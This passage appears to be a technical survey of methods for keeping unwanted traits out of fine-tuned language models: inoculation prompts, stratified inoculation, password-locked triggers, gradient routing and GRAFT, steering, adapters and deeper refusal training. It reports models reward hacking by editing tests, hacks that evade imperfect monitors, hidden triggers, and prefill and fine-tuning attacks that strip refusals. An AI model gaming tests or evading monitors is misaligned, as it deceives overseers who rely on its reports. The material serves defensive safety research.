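*Leakage* occurs when the unwanted behavior appears under prompts that do not ask for it. A test with no system prompt can miss it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4.1 and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested the models under several harmless system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" both brought misalignment back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

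A second test trained models on ordinary examples mixed with a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the question had the same formatting as the training examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona nearly vanished when there was no system prompt. It returned in almost 100 percent of answers under the inoculation prompt, and often under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time, although they differed only in the random seed used for training. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar wording, so the size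 of the problem is hard to predict.

Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones has the same weakness. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests. But when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3 percent of them were misaligned.

Two features of the Anthropic study, training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning, reduced leakage in smaller experiments, which may explain part of its success. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, the exact inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 11.6 percent of responses to unrelated questions, compared with 21.6 percent when they came from another model. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment.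 Training on a model's own answers did not help every model. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 percent after training on another model's answers, and 3.1 percent when those answers came with written reasoning. The reasoning usually noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have worked like a longer inoculation prompt. But training on answers generated in reasoning mode, with the reasoning deleted, gave a rate of 6.3 percent, so most of the drop did not depend on the reasoning text.

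A prompt can trigger leakage without resembling the training prompt in any way a person would notice. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal states that prompts produce in Qwen2.5 models. The more a prompt's state resembled those seen in inoculated training, the more strongly the prompt brought the behavior back. Similarity between internal states predicted leakage better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation, tested on two behaviors. If it holds more widely, a filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss many triggers.

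Even when the training prompt uses an unfamiliar word, other cues can bring out the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated models with an invented word learned during midtraining, a stage between initial training and post-training. The misalignment score was 0.21 under the default test prompt and rose to 0.38–0.51 when the prompt contained a cue such as "sandbox" or "quarantine".

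The wanted trait can also become tied to the prompt, which Riché and Warncke call *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may learn to use its new skill only when that sentence is present. This corresponds to a low $k$ in the formula above. Conditionalization also complicates the evidence for inoculation, because some of the drop in the unwanted trait may come from a general dependence on the training prompt, which an arbitrary fixed sentence could also have caused. Riché and Warncke examined seven setups but could not determine how much. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt sometimes restored the wanted trait, but it often restored the unwanted one too. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the model is also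 trained to predict the prompt text.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

Both problems have the same cause. If every training example contains the inoculation prompt, no example shows the model what to do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) introduced *stratified inoculation prompting*, which supplies the missing examples from a small clean subset that has the wanted trait but not the unwanted one.

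In the main experiments, 5 percent of the examples were clean, about 250 out of 5,000. The researchers repeated each about five times, so that clean examples filled 25 percent of the places in training, and dropped some mixed examples to keep the total the same. The mixed examples all had the inoculation prompt. The clean ones had varied prompts of four kinds:

- neutral instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant."
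- unrelated statements, such as a fact about honey
- requests for the opposite behavior, such as careful financial advice
- an explicit order not to follow the inoculation prompt

The last two kinds teach the model that a prompt can mention the unwanted behavior without calling for it. Removing either increased leakage slightly.

The researchers compared this with standard inoculation on the same data, in six setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored both traits from 0 to 100. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait across six families of prompts that did not ask for it, including harmless ones with similar wording. They measured the wanted trait under a standard assistant prompt.

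| Wanted / unwanted trait | Model size | Leakage, standard | Leakage, stratified | Wanted trait, standard | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 24B | 50.7 | 25.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 7B | 31.1 | 5.2 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 8B | 21.0 | 14.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 7B | 62.5 | 31.6 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
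| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 32B | 79.1 | 28.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 70B | 72.9 | 29.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Leakage fell in every setup, from an average of 53 to 22. Some of the remaining leakage predates fine-tuning, since the original models scored between 5 and 28 for the unwanted traits under the standard assistant prompt. The wanted trait was stronger in five setups, though two of those differences were within the margin of error. It was clearly weaker in the financial setup. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5 to 12.6 percent after training on financial advice, from 11.0 to 2.1 percent for sports, and from 29.3 to 10.6 percent for medicine.

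Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the result. Standard inoculation improved with the same repetitions but still did worse than the stratified version on both measures. The variety of prompts also mattered. In the French setup, without any repetition, giving the clean examples a single neutral prompt lowered leakage only from 31.4 to 28.9, while varied prompts lowered it to 9.8. The clean examples also had to be in French. When the researchers used plain English answers instead, the model hardly spoke French under the standard prompt, even though the mixed examples contained a lot of French.

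An alternative is to discard the mixed examples and train only on the clean 5 percent. A single pass over this subset retained too little of the wanted trait. Repeating it about 20 times retained nearly as much as stratified inoculation did, with less leakage. But in the financial setup, nearly half of the resulting model's responses were too garbled to score, so its low score there is weak evidence that leakage fell. When there were enough distinct clean examples to fill the whole training set, ordinary fine-tuning leaked less on average than stratified inoculation (16 versus 22). Inoculation is therefore mainly useful when clean examples are scarce.

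### The cost of a misfiled example

Someone has to decide which examples are clean, and the two possible mistakes have very different costs. The researchers simulated both by swapping answers at random:

| Share of the group misfiled | Leakage, mixed examples treated as clean | Leakage, clean examples treated as mixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
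| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Five percent of the clean subset is only about 12 examples, but with repetition they filled 60 of the 5,000 places in training and raised leakage by 7 points. When the researchers instead put clean answers into nearly 1,900 places under the inoculation prompt, leakage fell slightly. A mixed example with an ordinary prompt teaches the model exactly the behavior that the method is meant to prevent, and repeating it strengthens the effect, while a clean example with the inoculation prompt only teaches the model that it need not always comply.

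A filter for this method should therefore accept an example only when it is very likely to be clean, even if that means rejecting many good ones. This is feasible because the method needs few clean examples. Even a 1 percent subset greatly reduced leakage when repeated often enough. Real filters may do worse than the simulation suggests, because their mistakes are not random. If a monitor consistently overlooks one subtle kind of sabotage, examples of that kind will accumulate in the clean group.

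### Access that remains

Stratified inoculation does not remove the unwanted trait. In the French setup, the exact inoculation prompt still produced a capitals score of 90.6, while other requests for capitals produced only 14.0. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested two ways of restricting access to the trait.

*Backdoor dilution* deliberately uses the harmless filtering error. It replaces some of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, so the model learns to comply only some of the time. The unwanted trait under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced, so replacing half of them about halved it. The model largely retained the wanted trait. However, anyone who knows the prompt can keep trying and will probably elicit the unwanted trait within a few attempts.

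*Password-locked inoculation* adds a condition to the prompt on the mixed examples so that it requests the trait only when a password, the rare string "dziew", is present. Some clean examples contain the same condition with a wrong password. With the right password, the unwanted traits scored between 70 and 97. With a missing, wrong or altered password, the highest score in each of the six setups was between 7 and 40. A company could delete the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

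The password also worked to some extent without the inoculation prompt. With an ordinary assistant prompt, it produced scores of 55 for dangerous medical advice and 46 for sycophancy. The password also made the unlocked behavior worse. In the sports setup, emergent misalignment reached 50 percent with both the inoculation prompt and the password, compared with 26 percent with the inoculation prompt in a model trained on the same data without passwords. The researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that would unlock the behavior, as an attacker would.

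In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new token while the rest of the model stays fixed, then use it as the inoculation prompt in place of the English instruction. They remove the token before release so users cannot type it. The method outperformed other forms of inoculation and worked on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis of the model's activations indicates that the model retains the harmful behavior, which is triggered by inputs that ordinary text cannot produce.

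## Confining unwanted behavior to removable parameters

Developers can have a model learn the unwanted behavior in a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters before release. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, leave the behavior in the released model, where a similar prompt may trigger it.

*Gradient routing* does this by controlling which parameters each training example may change. Normally, an example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies each part of the gradient by a *mask*. In its simplest form, the update to parameter $\theta_j$ is

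$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\sum_i m_j(x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $L(x_i)$ is the model's error on example $x_i$. The mask $m_j(x_i)$ is 1 if the example may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. For example, designers could let code with security holes change only one small block of neurons, then set that block to zero after training.

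Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. They routed the gradients from words in those stories to extra neurons, deleted the neurons, and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering out the labeled stories did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

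In another experiment, an agent on a small grid could go to a diamond or a ghost, but the training signal did not always show which one it had reached. The agent could tell in advance which squares were supervised. Penalizing it for reaching supervised ghosts taught it to avoid those and go to nearby unsupervised ones. Cloud and colleagues instead routed supervised episodes to two modules, one for each destination, and used only the diamond module after training. With 5 percent of squares supervised, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

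### How GRAFT uses an imperfect monitor

Penalties can fail when a monitor detects only some forms of reward hacking. The hacks it misses still earn full reward, however large the penalty on the others, so training can shift the model toward them. Discarding flagged attempts has the same weakness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), however, cites work in which training against a monitor could produce either honesty or evasion.

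Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, proposed using the monitor to decide where a model learns from an attempt instead of how much reward the attempt gets. Their method, GRAFT, was published in October 2026. It freezes a trained model and adds two small adapters of equal size to every layer. The *retained adapter* is for wanted behavior and the *removable adapter* is for unwanted behavior. Each training step has four parts:

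1. With both adapters active, the model makes several attempts at each task.
2. Each attempt gets its usual reward. The monitor flags some attempts, but this does not change their reward.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, at twice the usual strength.
4. The model also attempts *anchor* tasks with only the retained adapter active, and these attempts update only that adapter.

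After training, designers delete the removable adapter.

If the monitor's output does not affect the reward, a hack it misses gets no more reward than an equally successful hack it catches, so training does not favor undetected hacks over detected ones. If the model keeps using a detectable hack, the monitor can keep sending the resulting updates to the removable adapter.

The doubling in step 3 serves the same purpose. Without it, blocking one of two equal adapters would halve the pressure toward flagged behavior. Detected hacks would then spread more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

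Routing also requires a change in how training compares attempts. The standard algorithm reinforces attempts that receive more than the average reward for the same task. Suppose two flagged hacks and an honest success each receive a reward of 1, and an honest failure receives 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest success scores +0.25 and the honest failure scores −0.75. Only these two attempts update the retained adapter, and their scores sum to −0.5. GRAFT uses the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, so their scores become +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero.

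Anchor training is needed because the released model has only the retained adapter. The other updates never train the model with only that adapter active, so the retained adapter could come to depend on the one that designers will delete.

Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters, a common type that modifies existing weight matrices, separated the behaviors less well than new neurons did. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same matrix, so training on an unflagged attempt tends to push both in the same direction.

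### The arithmetic experiment

Ward and colleagues first tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each task, the model had to reach a target number by writing an arithmetic expression that used each of several given numbers once. It returned its solution and the code for testing it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test, so it could cheat by changing the test or the problem. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating but missed two other kinds.

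The researchers started with a model they had fine-tuned to cheat occasionally, so that cheating would develop more consistently during reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| No intervention | More than half |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | About 26%, all undetected |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
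| GRAFT, both adapters active | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The developers of such a model would see high rewards and no flagged attempts. Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who saw only reward and flagged hacks and chose among the models trained without GRAFT. The chosen model had been trained with a penalty and hacked in 28 percent of attempts.

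GRAFT's final model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. This matched the best of the other methods. Two adapters without routing did as well, so routing accounts for the drop in hacking but not the gain in skill. Training on just the anchor tasks, which were ordinary programming problems, improved arithmetic only slightly.

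Inoculation prompting reduced hacking in this experiment but did not eliminate it, and the resulting models solved fewer problems. But it matched GRAFT on both hacking and problem solving in a variant where only half the tasks allowed cheating. In that variant, a model that cheated whenever it could was still able to learn arithmetic from the other tasks, and every method produced about the same ability to solve problems without cheating.

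### Smaller and larger tests

The researchers also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions about everyday objects and could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually". The monitor detected only some of these words. Across the six environments, penalties and filtering nearly eliminated detected hacks but left high rates of undetected ones. GRAFT reduced total hacking more than any other method tested, and models trained with it still outperformed the original model at the intended tasks.

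In these tests, the monitor still affected the reward for a fifth of all attempts. These anchor attempts used the same environments as the rest of training, with a penalty for flagged hacks.

Ward and colleagues then weakened the monitor so that it flagged only 50, 25 or 10 percent of the hacks it could recognize. At every level, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than models trained with the penalty method. Even at 10 percent, they often hacked much less than a model with no intervention, but they often did worse on the intended task.

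Some of that loss may occur because honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting one can remove useful skills. GRAFT also cannot teach a behavior the model never tries. In a harder version of a sorting environment, the model attempted the hack on every prompt and never practiced sorting. Penalties did slightly better there because they made some honest attempts worthwhile.

The results also depended on anchor training in some environments. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six small environments and below the original model's performance in another. Leaving it out made no significant difference in the arithmetic experiment. Hack-free anchor tasks may be hard to find, though the small environments show that they are not always necessary.

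The largest test trained Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training data consisted of other models' attempts at long programming tasks, and half of the attempts contained reward hacks. The researchers labeled a random fifth of the hacks and routed those to the removable adapter. Almost all the other examples updated both adapters.

They evaluated the models on 99 new tasks, first instructing them to find a way around the intended solution. GRAFT's model never hacked. The original model hacked on about 30 percent of tasks, as did a model trained on data with every hack removed. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80 percent. GRAFT's model also solved as many tasks correctly as the one trained on the filtered data. The researchers note that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable in a product, but the result shows how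 strongly GRAFT reduced the tendency to hack.

Without the instruction, most other methods hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, so GRAFT had less room to improve on them. The method that used two adapters without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors and single-response tasks. Many production monitors are language models, whose errors may interact with routing differently. The researchers also chose environments where penalties fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice.

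### Preventative steering

*Preventative steering* adds the unwanted trait to the model's internal activations during training instead of learning it in removable parameters. Designers first collect responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite. They subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first, which gives a direction $v$ for the trait. During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the activations $h$ at one layer:

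$$\tilde h=h+\epsilon v$$

The strength $\epsilon$ stays fixed during training, and designers remove the vector before the model is used. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector reduces the pressure to learn the trait.

*Shifting the Gradient* compared steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B, using training answers that were both malicious and written in capitals. To compare the methods at similar side effects, the researchers adjusted both until the model learned about half as much capitalization as it did without protection. On a scale of 0 to 100, malice after training was 91.9 without protection, compared with 31.5 for inoculation prompts and 37.5 for steering at those settings. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

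Steering was much better than inoculation prompts at reducing a trait that the model already had. When a very malicious model was trained further on malicious answers, its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without protection, but only 0.7 points lower with a rotating set of three inoculation prompts. A single fixed prompt worked better than a rotating set. In a milder case, steering reduced a score of 34.3 to 2.1, while fixed prompts reduced it to an average of 25.6.

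Measurements of the gradient suggest why. Ordinary training on malicious answers pushed the model's activations further in the direction of malice. An inoculation prompt reduced that push to nearly zero. The steering vector reversed it, so training with the vector can reduce an existing trait as well as prevent a new one. But when the researchers removed this part of the gradient, steering still gave some protection and inoculation prompts worked as before, so other effects must contribute.

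Steering can also do worse than prompting. In the arithmetic experiment, it reduced hacking without eliminating it. Ward and colleagues then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The steered models solved an average of 36 percent, while the models trained with inoculation prompts solved 61 percent, about the same as the starting model. Each average comes from three runs, and results varied widely between runs.

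Steering may also change behavior that designers did not mean to affect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on examples of flattery or fabricated facts while steering against the same trait. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but the trait often remained. Even at the highest steering strength, fabrication scores were between 70 and 95 percent.

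Steering changed refusals more than it changed fabrication. Without steering, the models trained on fabricated facts complied with 61 to 91 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests. The strongest steering reduced this to between 4 and 22 percent. Fine-tuning on the fabricated facts had apparently weakened refusals, and steering may have counteracted this.

The effects for flattery were smaller and less consistent. In the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance on HarmBench stayed at 48 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues recommend evaluating steering on several safety benchmarks, because stable capability scores do not show that steering leaves safety unchanged.

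### Inoculation adapters

An *inoculation adapter* supplies the unwanted trait through a removable set of weights. *Inoculation Adapters*, published in June 2026, describes three stages:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on examples that mix the wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Delete the first adapter and release the model with the second.

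GRAFT's removable adapter learns during the main training from whatever the monitor flags. An inoculation adapter needs its own examples in advance, but they can cover a different subject from the main training data. For instance, the researchers trained one on general conversations rewritten to be misaligned, then used it while training a model on dangerous sports advice in French. They wanted the model to learn only the French. Examples from the same source as the main training data worked no better on average.

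The tests covered nine setups across five model families. On average, the method suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. Two variants that adjust how strongly the inoculation adapter acts on each input preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The results are too uncertain to establish the size of any advantage over prompting or steering.

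Inoculation adapters had the clearest advantage with traits that a prompt cannot bring out. In one setup, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher the model did not know, and the aim was for it to learn French but not the cipher. In another, the trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce on request. A third used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions and responded to them unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups. Steering worked well in two, and inoculation adapters were among the best in all three.

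Inoculation adapters also caused less leakage than inoculation prompting. The researchers tested prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. In three setups where such prompts caused leakage after inoculation prompting, the basic adapter added no detectable leakage. The adapter variants leaked more than the basic adapter but less than inoculation prompting. An automated search for other triggers found none in the basic adapter beyond those already in the original model, which the researchers consider weak evidence that the adapter added none.

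An adapter with random weights gave almost no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave less than one trained on the trait designers want to remove. The benefit therefore depends largely on the adapter producing the unwanted behavior.

### Do undetected forms end up in the same place?

GRAFT also relies on the hacks the monitor catches resembling the ones it misses. Undetected hacks update both adapters. If they changed both equally, the retained adapter would learn to hack, and deleting the other would not remove the behavior. Cloud and colleagues proposed that *absorption* prevents this. In their account, labeled examples first build features for the behavior in the removable part. Similar unlabeled examples then use and strengthen those features, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to develop its own.

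Shilov, Cloud and colleagues made the most direct measurements in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained small models on English and Spanish stories, leaving some of the Spanish text unlabeled, and tried to confine Spanish to removable parameters. They then deleted those parameters and measured how much Spanish remained. In one case, a model that had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7 percent as many.

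This share decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a separate test, unlabeled Spanish text changed the removable parameters more, in relative terms, than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. The two languages changed the rest of the network by more similar amounts, so the separation was less clear there.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from an 800-million-parameter model. The method, GRAM, routes specialized subjects such as virology and cybersecurity to separate modules during initial training. When half of the training data was unlabeled, deleting a module left the model about as good at that module's subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. When the researchers instead filtered out the labeled data, the figure was 85 percent. They suspect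 that absorption explains the result but did not test this directly. Anthropic, which supported the research, has not applied GRAM to its Claude models and warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

In both studies, the unlabeled examples were a random sample of the same material as the labeled ones, unlike the hacks that a real monitor tends to miss. The test on Qwen3-32B also used random labels, so it does not address systematic errors.

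The arithmetic experiment used a monitor with systematic errors, but undetected hacks never became common under GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from them once it was earning rewards through detected hacks. Their rarity is a benefit of leaving the monitor out of the reward, but it also means the experiment barely tested where undetected hacks are learned.

The small environments provide a better test, because in some of them the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. Deleting the removable adapter usually eliminated those hacks too. Absorption may explain this, or the removable adapter may have already made undetected hacks likely, leaving the retained adapter little to learn, as with an inoculation prompt. GRAFT did better than a fixed inoculation adapter on Qwen3-32B, so the second explanation may not be complete. But preliminary measurements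 in the small environments did not show the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues found.

Some evidence also suggests that the removable adapter can learn a general tendency to cheat. After the arithmetic training, Ward and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a similar format. With both adapters active, it cheated on 39.6 percent of them, mostly in a way that had been impossible during training. Deleting the removable adapter reduced this to 9.9 percent, slightly below the starting model's rate. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the model cheated about as often as the starting model even with both adapters active, and deleting one adapter lowered its performance by 3 to 7 points.

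The clearest failure came when the researchers swapped which form of a hack was detected and which was not. GRAFT still nearly eliminated hacking in two environments, but in a third, where the model had to add numbers, the final model hacked about 60 percent of the time. The removable adapter apparently did not generalize from the detected form to the undetected one. Developers relying on the same monitor would not notice the failure, because the monitor does not detect the remaining hacks.

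## Protecting learned safety behavior from later training

A model that has learned to behave safely can lose that behavior when developers train it on something else. Suppose a company takes a chat model that refuses dangerous requests and fine-tunes it on arithmetic. Both skills use many of the same parameters, so an update that improves the model's arithmetic can also make it less likely to refuse. The training doesn't penalize this because the new data contains no dangerous requests.

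Refusals are especially easy to lose because ordinary safety training changes surprisingly little of what a model writes.

### A few tokens deep

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time.

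Refusal openings account for most of the reduction in harmful answers. When researchers made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma-7B. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

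Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models and their base versions the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening got longer.

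Little in the training data teaches a model to do more than open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward would penalize. Opening with a refusal is therefore a proxy that scores as well in training as not helping with the harmful request.

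Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a shallow change. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the first few tokens of its answers changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes two ways to protect safety behavior from later training. The first adds training examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, so the model learns to recover. The second limits how far later fine-tuning can move the probabilities of the first few tokens.

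### Why the signal fades along the answer

Safety training usually covers the whole refusal, but only the opening changes. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how predictable the rest of a refusal is. As with inoculation prompts, a model learns little from text it already predicts with high probability. For example, after "I cannot fulfill your", a base model might give "request" a probability of 0.98.

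Their theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At those positions, the gradient of the model's predictions satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\|< C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{:t}$ is the answer so far, and $C$ limits how strongly the parameters $\theta$ affect the model's raw token scores. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the gradient is at most $0.14C$. But real text is less predictable. In two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off, and Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the bound is $C$ and the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction, so the measurements support the direction of the effect but not its size.

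Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. To find where safety training was incomplete, they look for *base-favored tokens*, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these were punctuation and formatting rather than harmful words, but penalizing them while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its answers reduced the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening from 47.5 to 0.2 percent.

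To get the same effect without running two models at once, Bach and colleagues trained the penalty into the model. The model also learned to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of safety training by extrapolating 20 percent beyond the safety-trained model's scores. They compared this with the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training | Attacks supplying a harmful opening | Attacks using optimized text | After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions |
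|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.0 | 51.0 | 21.4 |
| Recovery examples | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Penalty and teacher | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The first two columns are attack success rates in percent. The paper calls the last column a rejection rate but treats lower values as safer. By that measure, recovery examples protected the model from later fine-tuning as well as the more elaborate method did.

Newer methods also spread the effect of safety training across more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preferences in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to a decision, which moves the effect of training into the assessment. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe,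 so safety continues to depend heavily on that one point in the answer.

Lyu and colleagues argue that making refusals longer may not be enough, because a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long refusal. They therefore place harmful passages at random positions in refusals, select the one most likely to redirect the current model, and train the model to recover from it.

### Damage from harmless data

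Harmless data can weaken refusals too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that this can happen even without the few examples commonly blamed for it, which push against the parameters that refusals depend on. Such examples are enough to weaken refusals, but filtering them out would not always prevent the problem. Training on harmless data left the model's internal representation of danger in place but altered later layers that turn this representation into a refusal. The model retained the information but did not use it, much as when Nguyen and Lin compressed harmful prompts.

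Another possible safeguard is to allow only updates that avoid safety-relevant directions in the model's parameters. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection is unstable. The first updates may avoid those directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend later updates toward them, and a constraint calculated only at the start would not prevent this. Under three conditions on this geometry, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large.

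### Selective generalization

New data can teach a bad trait as well as weaken a good one. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues looked for ways to let a new skill spread broadly without an accompanying trait spreading too. One of the researchers had previously fine-tuned a model on risky but seemingly harmless economic decisions, and the model then came to prefer conspiracy-theory media.

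They gave each method a small set of examples of good behavior, less than a quarter the size of the training data. The set did not cover all the situations in which bad behavior might appear, because developers cannot expect to cover them all either. The seven methods were:

- **Mixing** adds the alignment examples to the training data, with normal or increased weight.
- **A KL penalty** discourages the model from changing its predictions on the alignment examples.
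- **A representation penalty** discourages changes to the model's internal activations on those examples.
- **Gradient projection** removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient from the alignment data.
- **Direct preference optimization** trains the model to prefer one answer to another.
- **O-LoRA** learns the task and the alignment data in separate adapters and keeps their changes at right angles.
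- **Safe LoRA** modifies the task adapter using the difference between the weights of the base model and its aligned version.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad advice on medical questions but behave well everywhere else, to test whether a method can confine a behavior to the subject where it was taught. The alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

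Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and scores below 80 counted as misaligned because the original Qwen3-8B never scored that low. Every method lost some of the trained behavior in order to preserve general alignment. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than more sophisticated methods, and training longer with it improved the trade-off further. Mixing in the 300 examples slightly reduced general alignment, but a more diverse set of safety examples worked better. Separate work on the same medical data also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing.

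A loss with this penalty has the form

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\text{align}}}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each token of an alignment example, $x$ is the text before it. Because the penalty applies only to the alignment examples, the model remains free to change its answers on the task.

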